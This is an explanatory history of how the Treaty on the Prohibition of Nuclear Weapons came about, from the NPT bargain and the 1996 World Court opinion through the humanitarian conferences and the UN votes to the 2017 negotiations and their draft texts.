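# The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons: Negotiating a Ban Without the Nuclear Powers

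## The nuclear treaty system before the ban

On 7 July 2017, at a United Nations conference in New York, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), often called the ban treaty. It was the first global treaty to outlaw the possession, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nine states that have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) did not take part. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, and its parties ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with the nuclear powers still outside it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

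Two claims about the treaty have been in dispute since the day of the vote. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that supporters hailed it as a tool to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, meaning a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is written into law. They hoped a stronger norm would discourage more states from seeking the weapons and spur the states that already had them to disarm. The Dutch delegation objected that the treaty could undermine the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), to which almost every state belongs, by dividing a regime that already worked, at least in part. The American official Chris Ford called the ban "ineffective at best" and possibly "deeply counterproductive". Both claims could be true, because a treaty could strengthen a norm among some states and still set them against others.

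### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The vote in New York adopted the treaty's text but did not bind any state to it. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join, and general treaty law obliges it in the meantime to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It becomes a party when it ratifies the treaty, formally declaring its consent to be bound, usually after its parliament approves. A state that never signed can join in one step by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

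Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind anyone. The NPT had to be ratified by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states, according to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The ban treaty needed fifty ratifications, which could come from any states.

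A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the ban treaty puts no legal duty on the nine states with nuclear weapons, none of which has joined. A rule can still bind states outside a treaty if it becomes customary international law, which can happen when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Even then, a state that objected openly and consistently while the custom was forming can usually claim an exemption.

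### The bargain of 1968

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* (2017) reports that 191 states have joined, more than have joined any other arms limitation agreement.

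The treaty is a bargain between the two classes. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article IV preserves the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to exchange the technology. Article VI obliges every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

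These promises are not equally precise. A non-nuclear-weapon state's duty starts on the day it joins, and inspectors check compliance. Article VI provides for no inspectors, forum or timetable. Its phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, and it sets no date for disarmament. The legal scholar Marco Roscini calls the article "perhaps the most ambiguous provision" of the treaty, and notes that the nuclear-weapon states had resisted including any disarmament element in the text (Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*). The NPT was originally set to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. This gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage, because they could hold out the prospect of letting the treaty lapse. They lost that leverage in May 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

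The 1967 date also closed the first class to any state that tested later. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, unless the parties amended the treaty, which would require the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, and its status is still in dispute. The literature therefore uses "nuclear-weapon states" for the five that the NPT recognises and "nuclear-armed states" for all nine that have the weapons.

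Another group of states has no nuclear weapons but relies on an ally's. These include most NATO members, Japan and Australia, and are usually called umbrella states because they are under an ally's "nuclear umbrella". The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the 2017 conference. It voted against the treaty, and its delegates said one reason was that the treaty was incompatible with their NATO obligations.

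The nuclear umbrella provides deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent an attack on itself or its allies by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat deters only if an adversary believes it, so a state that relies on deterrence keeps weapons ready and reserves the right to use them. A treaty that bans threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them therefore conflicts with the defence policies of both the nuclear-armed states and the far more numerous umbrella states.

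### What the World Court decided in 1996

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal judicial organ, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court replied on 8 July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice to the body that requested it but is not binding (Arms Control Association, 1996).

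The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the official summary of the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion. The fourteen judges agreed unanimously that no rule of international law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and found by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively prohibits it. The Court observed that states had banned biological and chemical weapons by specific treaties but had concluded no such treaty for nuclear weapons, an absence that campaigners later called the legal gap. The Court found no prohibition in customary law either. Large majorities in the General Assembly had called for one year after year, but a substantial part of the international community still adhered to deterrence, and the Court held that this tension kept a customary rule from emerging.

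The judges then applied the general law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and unnecessary suffering to soldiers. They split seven to seven, and the president of the Court, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to pass a finding that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. In the same finding, the Court said it could not conclude definitively whether the threat or use would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with the survival of a state at stake.

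The judges on each side of the seven-to-seven tie held different views on whether nuclear weapons could be lawful. Three of the seven who voted no (Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma) had also rejected the finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed, so they found the text too permissive. Stephen Schwebel, the vice-president, voted no for nearly the opposite reason. He thought that events had shown the threat or use of nuclear weapons to be lawful in extraordinary circumstances, and that a court with no view on the supreme issue of the age would have done better not to answer. Gilbert Guillaume, who also voted no, held that the law cannot deny a state its ultimate means of survival. Among those who voted yes, Carl-August Fleischhauer believed that nuclear weapons could be a justified last resort, while Bedjaoui insisted that nobody should interpret the Court's uncertainty as leaving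 room for their lawfulness.

Both sides could cite the Court's opinion in support of their position. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the Court ruled nuclear weapons "generally illegal". That somewhat overstates the ruling, which covered the threat and use of nuclear weapons but not their possession, and left open whether threat or use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Judge Guillaume read this open question as implicitly recognizing that policies of deterrence are legal.

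The judges found unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. Article VI mentions only pursuing them, but the Court reasoned that the parties to the NPT, then 182 states, must also achieve a precise result through negotiation, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. The opinion gave states without nuclear weapons a strong argument that endless talks do not satisfy Article VI, but no means of enforcement. It also did not settle where the negotiations should take place.

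### Forums in which one state can say no

The two obvious places to negotiate nuclear disarmament both worked by consensus, so a decision failed if any participating state objected. This rule is attractive in arms control, since a state is unlikely to disarm because others have outvoted it, and a text that everyone accepts is more likely to be carried out. But it also gives every participant a veto, including the states whose weapons are under discussion.

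The first place was the NPT's own review conference, where the parties meet every five years to examine how the treaty is working and, if possible, agree on further steps. The treaty does not require consensus there. Its article on review conferences does not specify how they make decisions, and other parts of the treaty refer to majorities. The parties decide by consensus as a matter of practice, so a decision can be blocked without anyone formally casting a veto. In May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward, because he saw there was no consensus. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), this was the third failure in a row.

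The second was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 65 states that describes itself as the world's single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. All nine nuclear-armed states are members. It and its predecessors produced the NPT, the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Conference has negotiated nothing since. It requires consensus on procedure as well as substance, so all members must agree on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything. According to NTI's *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, a reference page by a nuclear security non-profit, they agreed on one in only two years between 1996 and 2022: 1998 and 2009.

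The members disagree about which of four subjects should come first: nuclear disarmament, a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium from which bombs are made), an arms race in outer space, or guarantees that nuclear-armed states will not attack states without the weapons. Some members will allow progress on one subject only if there is progress on another. The 2009 programme seemed to offer a solution until Pakistan, citing its national security, refused to let it go ahead. Dawn reported that Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, complained to the delegates that members were using consensus as a "de facto veto power". A new American proposal early in 2016 also failed. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that Pakistan, China and Russia had blocked it.

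Informal discussions filled the gap, which irritated some participants. In August 2015 Mexico said three years of working groups had produced "useless outcomes". The Arms Control Association's *UN Disarmament Body Still Stalemated* records this remark and similar criticism from Austria. Both countries were later among the leading sponsors of the ban. Their complaint still largely applies. In 2025 the Conference's subsidiary body on nuclear disarmament held eight half-day meetings, where it discussed "areas of possible convergence related to the possible future work of the subsidiary body" (Conference on Disarmament, 2025).

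When Pakistan took over the Conference's presidency in August 2026, its ambassador, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, argued that the consensus rule was not to blame, since the same body had negotiated its landmark treaties under essentially the same procedures. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reported his remark that if the passengers cannot agree where to go, one should not blame the bus. Pakistan is not neutral on this question, but the point has some force. Consensus did not prevent agreement in 1968 or 1992, so it cannot by itself explain the lack of new treaties since 1996. When states disagree, however, the rule lets a single member block action indefinitely.

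The test-ban treaty had already shown that changing forums could get around a veto over a treaty's text but still leave states able to block its entry into force. India refused its consent to the final text in Geneva in 1996, so the treaty's backers took it to the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not, including the United States and China, which signed it in 1996.

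## From the humanitarian conferences to a UN negotiating mandate

Between 2010 and 2016, a group of states without nuclear weapons turned a humanitarian concern into a UN mandate to negotiate a ban. They worked with the Red Cross and civil-society campaigners in what diplomats came to call the Humanitarian Initiative. Its members asked what nuclear weapons do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors, whereas earlier negotiations had mostly dealt with arsenals, deterrence and the balance between the powers.

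### The Red Cross and the 2010 review conference

On 20 April 2010, shortly before that year's NPT review conference, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addressed the diplomats accredited in Geneva. In his speech, *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, Kellenberger (2010) argued that the debate could not rest on military doctrine and power politics alone and "must ultimately be about human beings". The ICRC had just studied how well it and other agencies could help victims of nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. It found little international capacity and no realistic, coordinated plan.

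A nuclear explosion destroys the hospitals and emergency services that would treat the injured. Radiation also damages the gut and bone marrow, so survivors of the blast may soon face dehydration, infection and severe bleeding, and later a higher risk of some cancers. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the death toll grew two- to three-fold over the five years after the bombings.

Kellenberger found it hard to imagine any use of nuclear weapons that would comply with the law of war. But he asked governments, whatever their view of the law, to make sure that nobody used the weapons again. This avoided the legal question on which the World Court had split in 1996. He also called for a binding treaty to prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

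The NPT parties took up the theme in May, when all of them, including the five nuclear-weapon states, accepted a final document expressing "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The document also contained a 64-point action plan, with 22 actions on disarmament. Supporters of the Humanitarian Initiative later treated the sentence on consequences as permission to pursue the subject, while the nuclear-weapon states argued that the action plan was the agreed programme and that nobody should be distracted from it.

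In November 2011 the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement appealed to all states to conclude negotiations on a binding agreement "with urgency and determination", as Global Issues' *'Humanitarian Diplomacy' Fights Nukes* (2013) reports. Six months later Norway and Switzerland led 16 states in a joint statement on the humanitarian side of disarmament, and a growing number of governments endorsed later versions.

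| Date | Meeting | States joining the statement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | NPT preparatory meeting | 16 |
| October 2012 | General Assembly, First Committee | 35 |
| April 2013 | NPT preparatory meeting | 80 |
| October 2013 | General Assembly, First Committee | 125 |
| October 2014 | General Assembly, First Committee | 155 |
| April 2015 | NPT review conference | 159 |

A joint statement needs no consensus, because governments that object cannot stop the others from delivering it. Signing one also creates no legal duty. Even so, most umbrella states did not sign the main statement for years because it declared that the survival of humanity required that nuclear weapons never be used again "under any circumstances". Governments that rely on an ally's threat to use the weapons in some circumstances could not easily agree to this, and Australia delivered a rival statement for them that left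 the phrase out. Japan refused to sign the main statement in April 2013, then changed its position after criticism from campaigners and the mayor of Nagasaki. By 2015, NATO members Denmark, Iceland and Norway had also signed.

### Oslo, March 2013

Norway invited governments to a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Delegations from 127 states attended, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaigners. The programme, *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), lists the president of the ICRC and António Guterres, then the UN's refugee chief, among the opening speakers. Norway had not planned any negotiation or declaration. Disarmament Insight (2013), a specialist blog, described the meeting as simply an opportunity to assess evidence.

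Experts discussed the first response to a detonation and then its longer-term effects on health, development and the environment. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, presented his own conclusions as chair in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013). He judged it unlikely that any state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency, and thought it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so. He added that past use and testing had demonstrated devastating immediate and long-term effects, and that the effects of a detonation would cross national borders. These cross-border effects gave every state a reason to take part in the discussion, whether or not it had nuclear weapons or nuclear enemies.

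India and Pakistan attended, but the five nuclear-weapon states stayed away together and sent several governments a coordinated text on the eve of the conference explaining why. *After Oslo* (Borrie and Caughley 2013), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces the text in full. The five wrote that they understood the serious consequences of nuclear weapons use and that a nuclear war could have no winners. They objected that the conference would "divert discussion away from practical steps" towards further reductions. They preferred what they called a practical step-by-step approach, in which disarmament proceeds through a series of measures that the nuclear-armed states accept, such as a test ban and limits on fissile material.

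On 5 March, while the Oslo conference was still going on, their ambassadors defended the decision at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to *The CD addresses Oslo* (Acheson and Dalbert, 2013), the British ambassador wanted all efforts to go into getting the Conference on Disarmament back to work. Russia's ambassador feared that talks elsewhere could fragment its agenda and eventually bring down the whole disarmament machinery. He wanted any discussion of humanitarian consequences held there, with every nuclear power present. China's ambassador was worried about the budget and the damage to existing bodies.

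The decision was also partly a matter of alliance management. According to BASIC (2013), a British and American security think tank, some of the five had earlier indicated that they would attend, but French sensitivities in particular led them to take a common position.

Borrie and Caughley found the argument about diversion weak. The deadlocked Conference on Disarmament had no agreed process from which Oslo could divert anyone. The lists of steps that the NPT parties adopted in 2000 and 2010 set no fixed order and did not rule out other measures, and the five NPT nuclear-weapon states had themselves retreated from some of the steps. Nor did they and the other nuclear-armed states agree on what a step-by-step process was. India told the Conference that it too favoured one, but meant negotiations there on global and non-discriminatory elimination. Acheson and Dalbert, who wrote for a group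 that campaigns for disarmament, added that the nuclear-weapon states were happy to use outside forums, such as the Nuclear Security Summit, for their own concerns.

The five had a better case on actual reductions, which had come from agreements and unilateral decisions that the nuclear-armed states themselves accepted. They were also right to suspect that the conferences might lead to something they did not want, but their boycott probably made this more likely. Borrie and Caughley think dissatisfaction with the boycott "almost certainly contributed" to the 80-state statement that South Africa read out seven weeks later.

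### Nayarit, February 2014

Mexico had offered in Oslo to host a second meeting. In November 2013 a British minister, Lord Wallace of Saltaire, told the House of Lords that his government had not yet received an invitation or decided whether to go, and repeated the concern about diverting attention from the 2010 action plan (Hansard, *Nuclear War*, 2013). All five stayed away again. India and Pakistan returned, and 146 states met in Nayarit, Mexico, on 13 and 14 February 2014.

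The second conference heard a wider range of evidence. CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, described presentations by UN agencies, academics, former military officers and the British think tank Chatham House on how a detonation would affect the climate, farming, human health and infrastructure. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also spoke. The chair, Mexico's vice-minister Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, reported in *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) that rebuilding infrastructure, trade, schools and health services would take several decades and that the poor would suffer most. He also said that it would not be possible to establish an adequate capacity to respond, whereas Eide had said only that it might not be.

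Participants also discussed accidents. The chair concluded that the risk of nuclear weapons being used was growing worldwide, because more states had them, hackers or human error could compromise their control systems, and terrorists might obtain them. Keeping weapons ready for quick launch increased the danger of mistaken or unauthorised use.

The evidence for this differed in kind from the evidence on consequences. Doctors and physicists can study the consequences using Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of nuclear tests, but nobody has a comparable record for calculating the probability of an accidental nuclear war. The chair gave no estimate. Eide had made a similar claim about Oslo. In *Foreword to Report from the Conference on the Humanitarian Impact*, Eide (2013) granted that there were fewer weapons than during the Cold War, but argued that the larger number of states with them created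 more potential for mishap and misunderstanding. That is plausible, but it does not establish that the total risk had risen.

Gómez Robledo ended with the political conclusion that the time had come for a diplomatic process, with a specific timeframe, towards a legally binding instrument. He said that in the past, states had eliminated weapons after outlawing them, and he called Nayarit "a point of no return". He presented these statements as the chair's view, not as a negotiated text. A text that needed the agreement of all 146 delegations, including the umbrella states, would be unlikely to have included them.

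Austria had offered to host the next conference. Rebecca Johnson, a co-chair of the campaign coalition ICAN, wrote in *Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014) that the challenge would be to continue in a process "open to all and blockable by none".

### Vienna, December 2014

The Vienna conference of 8 and 9 December 2014 was the largest yet, with 158 states. The United States and the United Kingdom attended for the first time. France declined to attend, and China sent a diplomat who registered as an academic. India and Pakistan took part as before.

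Britain and the United States attended the Vienna conference without changing their policies. In *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference*, the British ambassador, le Jeune d'Allegeershecque (2014), agreed that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences. The American envoy, Adam Scheinman, told delegates that his country stood with all those who sought a world without nuclear weapons and would work towards it through existing tools such as the NPT. Neither government needed to dispute the evidence on consequences, because they disagreed with the ban's supporters about what followed from it.

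Austria, as host, issued *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) under its sole responsibility. The report found that a detonation's effects on the environment, the climate, health and social order could be global and might even threaten human survival. It also found that nuclear tests had left contamination that was still measurable in the atmosphere and that disproportionately harmed women and children. An adequate capacity for relief would probably never exist, according to the report, but coordinated preparation might reduce the effects of an event such as a terrorist attack with an improvised device.

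Austria argued that even if an accidental nuclear explosion was unlikely, the consequences would be so catastrophic that the risk was unacceptable, and that only eliminating all nuclear weapons could remove it. This argument did not depend on a precise estimate of the probability. Supporters of deterrence would reply that elimination has risks too, including a greater risk of large conventional wars. The conference had not set out to compare these risks with those of keeping nuclear weapons.

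The Vienna conference also added a session on law. Austria reported that no comprehensive rule prohibited the possession, transfer, production and use of nuclear weapons, and that the new evidence cast further doubt on whether anyone could ever use them lawfully.

The delegations still disagreed about what to do. Most wanted a legal framework for eliminating nuclear weapons, some defended the step-by-step approach, and many supported a new instrument to prohibit the weapons. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014), 44 of the 158 states present spoke in favour of a ban treaty. That was little more than a quarter, although three conferences had been held and 155 states had by then signed the joint statement.

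### From the Austrian Pledge to the Humanitarian Pledge

After reading out its summary in Vienna, Austria issued a second document, the *Austrian Pledge* (2014), "solely in her national capacity" and without binding any other participant. Austria promised to pursue measures to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", and to work with states, international organisations, the Red Cross, parliamentarians and campaigners to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate these weapons.

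The document did not mention a ban treaty by name, which made it easier for governments that had not decided on one to endorse it. But it was more demanding than the joint statement, because endorsing it meant accepting that the law had a gap and that states should fill it. Austria opened it for other states to endorse, and 66 had done so by the time the NPT review conference met in New York in April 2015.

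The conference's poor progress gave the pledge its largest boost. Supporters of the Humanitarian Initiative had come with high hopes, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, but after four weeks the parties could not agree on a final document. As agreement became less likely, more governments endorsed the pledge, and in May Austria renamed it the Humanitarian Pledge because it was no longer Austria's alone. It had 107 endorsements by the end of the conference and 127 by October 2016.

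The endorsers were states without nuclear weapons, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Japan, which had signed the joint statement, would not endorse the pledge. The statement had 159 signatories and the pledge had 127 endorsers, which suggests that about 30 governments shared the concern but did not support the proposed remedy.

### How ICAN worked

These governments' main non-governmental partner was the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and co-president of an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, proposed it in 2005 after an earlier NPT review conference failed. ICAN launched in 2007, modeled on the campaign that helped win the 1997 treaty against landmines. It is a coalition of independent partner groups that lobby their own governments, and an office in Geneva coordinates them. By late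 2022 it had more than 600 partners in over 100 countries.

Norway paid for much of the early expansion and made ICAN the official civil-society partner of the Oslo conference, which gave campaigners unusual access. ICAN's 50 delegates met with government delegations, and ICAN could comment at the end of every substantive session and at the close of the conference, according to the introduction to its *Together we will make this world free of nuclear weapons* (2013). Reaching Critical Will's *Vienna conference on humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons opens* (2014) reports that more than 600 activists met to prepare before the Vienna conference.

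Between conferences, ICAN circulated medical and environmental research, kept a public list of the states that had endorsed the pledge, and embarrassed governments that resisted. In Australia, it used a freedom of information request to obtain documents showing that the government was working against the initiative.

It is hard to say how much of the outcome to credit to ICAN. Governments drafted the joint statements, hosted the conferences and cast the votes, and campaigners spoke at Oslo because Norway let them. The campaign also ran short of money when a new Norwegian government took office later in 2013 and reduced its support. But ICAN's partners could press a government from inside its own country, which a foreign diplomat cannot easily do. The umbrella states were the most exposed to this pressure. A few of them signed the joint statement, but the campaign did not persuade them to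 support a ban.

### A working group that could vote

Supporters of a ban had statements, findings and a pledge, but no body with authority to start negotiations, so they went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The Assembly had already set up a working group on disarmament in 2013, proposed by Austria, Mexico and Norway and opposed by the five nuclear-weapon states as another distraction. Late in 2015, after the review conference failed, the Assembly created a new group with the more specific task of addressing the legal measures, provisions and norms needed to attain and maintain a world without nuclear weapons.

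The Open-ended Working Group, so called because any UN member could take part, met for three sessions in Geneva in 2016 under a Thai ambassador, Thani Thongphakdi. Unlike the Conference on Disarmament, which also meets in Geneva, the group was a body of the General Assembly and worked under the Assembly's rules, so a majority could adopt a report if members could not agree on one.

The most ambitious option before participants was a comprehensive convention that would prohibit nuclear weapons and set out a timetable and inspections for destroying them. Cuba wanted this, and regarded a ban alone as important but insufficient. But nobody could plan the dismantling of arsenals in detail without the states that owned them.

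A shorter treaty could prohibit nuclear weapons and leave most details of their elimination for later, so that states could negotiate it without waiting for the nuclear-armed states. Many states, including Algeria, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, spoke in favour of opening negotiations on such a treaty. The umbrella states proposed the step-by-step approach under a newer name, calling it a "progressive" or "building-blocks" approach.

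All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, so the opposition within it came from their allies. In August the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to adopt a final report that recommended a conference in 2017 to negotiate a prohibition. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 22 could have blocked the report. NTI notes that every vote against came from an ally of the United States.

### The resolution and its votes

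Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa turned the recommendation into a draft resolution. Norway and Switzerland, which had led the first joint statement, were no longer part of the group. By the time Austria introduced the draft in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, it had 57 sponsors.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016) reproduces the resolution's main terms. The Assembly would convene a conference in 2017 to negotiate a binding treaty outlawing nuclear weapons, as a step "towards their total elimination". Delegates would meet in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July, with international organisations and civil society taking part. The conference would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure unless it agreed otherwise. This clause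 was important because without it delegates could have spent the first days arguing about consensus.

The committee voted on 27 October 2016 and adopted the draft by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United Nations record of the meeting lists every state's vote, and the nuclear-armed states did not vote as a bloc:

| Vote in the First Committee | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| In favour | North Korea |
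| Against | France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining | China, India, Pakistan |

North Korea had tested two nuclear devices that year, so its vote for negotiations is poor evidence that it supported a ban. The vote did not commit it to anything, and it did not attend the conference.

US allies were more united. Washington had urged NATO members in a paper that month to vote no, and 27 of the 28 did so, while the Netherlands abstained. Norway voted against the negotiations that had grown out of its own conference. Denmark, Iceland and Japan also voted no, although all three had signed the statement that nuclear weapons must never be used again under any circumstances. Switzerland abstained.

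The full Assembly adopted the text on 23 December as resolution 71/258, by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Sixteen fewer states voted than in October, but the share in favour was almost the same, at about 70 per cent, so the lower totals do not seem to reflect a loss of support.

Speaking for the United States before the committee vote, Robert Wood had called a ban polarizing and denied that any legal gap existed. An objection from one member would have blocked the proposal in the Conference on Disarmament, but in the General Assembly it counted as only one vote out of 177. The sponsors had avoided giving any one state a veto at every stage since 2012, because their joint statements and pledges needed only willing signatories and the conference chairs wrote their own conclusions.

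The change of forum also gave the nuclear-armed states less reason to attend. In Geneva they had to be present to block a decision, but in New York the majority could outvote them on any clause. Taking part would also have lent some authority to a treaty they did not want.

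## The 2017 negotiating conference and the boycott

More than 100 states sent delegates to New York on 16 February 2017 to settle how the conference would work. They confirmed Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, as its president, and then discussed whether states could veto decisions. Pytlak and Acheson (2017) report in *States discuss rules for nuclear ban negotiations* that India, which later joined the boycott, attended and asked whether the conference would uphold consensus. Guatemala and Ecuador wanted to keep the option of voting. The conference's rules required delegates to seek general agreement first, but allowed a two-thirds majority of states present and voting to decide matters of substance.

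Most of the open debate that day was about whether a single government could exclude a campaign group. Iran, with Syria's support, proposed that groups could attend only if no state objected. Ireland refused to accept this, and more than a dozen other delegations wanted to keep the more generous draft rule. They compromised on a footnote that let a government object to a group, with or without giving reasons.

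### The opening day

The negotiations began on 27 March in the General Assembly Hall. Just outside, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, and envoys from allied states explained why they were not going in. The British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, and the French deputy ambassador, Alexis Lamek, were among them. CNN's *US leads boycott of UN talks to ban nuclear weapons* reports that about 20 countries were represented beside her. Haley said that as a mother and daughter she wanted nothing more than a world without nuclear weapons, but that "we have to be realistic". She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. She said that almost 40 countries were staying out of the hall. *Nikki Haley On Why USA Not Part of UN Nuclear Confab* (Lee, 2017) states that reporters had been told in advance that there would be no questions.

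Her example was awkward because North Korea, unlike the United States, had voted for the negotiations. The Trump administration's boycott followed the Obama administration's opposition to the talks. Peace and Health Blog's *Family-friendly nukes* (2017) records that, of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, the United Kingdom and France took part in the event outside the hall.

Inside the hall, ICAN counted 115 states at the opening session, and about 130 took part over the week. Delegates heard a message from Pope Francis and speeches by Peter Maurer, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Toshiki Fujimori, a survivor of the Hiroshima bombing. *Banning the Bomb* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017), a daily record of the talks, describes Japan's speech as the most critical of the day. Japan's ambassador came to announce that Japan would take no further part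 and preferred practical measures such as a treaty on fissile material.

Beatrice Fihn, ICAN's director, said in May 2017 that almost all the nuclear-armed states had pressed smaller countries not to attend. Her account is a campaigner's, but it is consistent with the 2016 paper in which the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against the negotiations. Any such pressure seems to have had little effect on overall attendance, since more states took part than had voted in December to hold the conference.

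### Why the Netherlands came

The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, mainly because of its parliament, even though it hosts American nuclear bombs. Members had passed one motion calling for negotiations on a ban and another calling for the government to participate in substance. They reminded the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, of both motions in written questions (Koenders, 2016). In a letter published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2017), the government explained that it had abstained on the mandate because it could support a ban in principle, but any ban had to be compatible with its NATO membership.

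The Dutch government also hoped to act as a bridge between the countries that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and those that wanted to keep them, according to DutchNews.nl (2016). This was difficult because the second group had stayed away. On 28 March the Dutch delegate told a largely hostile audience that a pact without wide support from the nuclear powers would not be viable. Pacific Sentinel's *Netherlands rep speaks for NATO members in opposing nuke ban treaty* (2017) presented the speech as a statement on behalf of the absent NATO members. For the rest of the conference the Dutch were often the only delegation making NATO's arguments, and they could not offer concessions on behalf of the absent states.

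### Campaigners and the Red Cross at the table

Campaigners had more access than they usually get at arms control talks. They could speak at the end of each day in March, and on 30 March delegates spent most of the day questioning two panels of outside experts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations* lists 21 working papers from non-governmental organisations and six from states and international bodies. This count understates what governments contributed, because they also proposed amendments directly to the draft. Whyte Gómez attended a campaigners' rally on 17 June.

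Outsiders had less access once the bargaining began. From 28 June, delegates did much of their work in closed or off-the-record sessions, and they took only some of the outsiders' advice. Louis Maresca, the Red Cross committee's legal expert, argued that a ban on developing nuclear weapons made a separate ban on testing unnecessary, but delegates disagreed. They also rejected the explicit ban on military preparations to use the weapons that the committee wanted. The preamble kept a paragraph affirming a right to peaceful nuclear energy, despite objections from several campaign groups.

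Many of the detailed accounts of the talks come from people who had a stake in them. Sanders-Zakre's employer, the Arms Control Association, submitted a working paper. Ray Acheson, who wrote Reaching Critical Will's daily bulletin, campaigned for the ban and was one of the panellists. Their accounts are reliable on who proposed what, and the Dutch and Swiss statements at the end of the conference give the critics' side.

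### From the first draft to the last

Whyte Gómez published a first draft on 22 May. *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) describes it as a collection of points that states had broadly agreed on in March, with most of the contested proposals left out. The second session opened on 15 June, and Whyte Gómez issued two more full drafts before the final text.

| Subject | 22 May | 27 June | 3 July |
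|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of use | No ban | No ban | Ban |
| Testing | Ban on test explosions | Ban on test explosions | Ban on any test of a nuclear explosive device |
| Inspections | Basic IAEA agreement | Keep existing agreements | Keep existing agreements, with the basic one as a minimum |
| Nuclear-armed states | Disarm, then join | May join before disarming | Either order |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 50 | 50 |
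| Notice of withdrawal | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |

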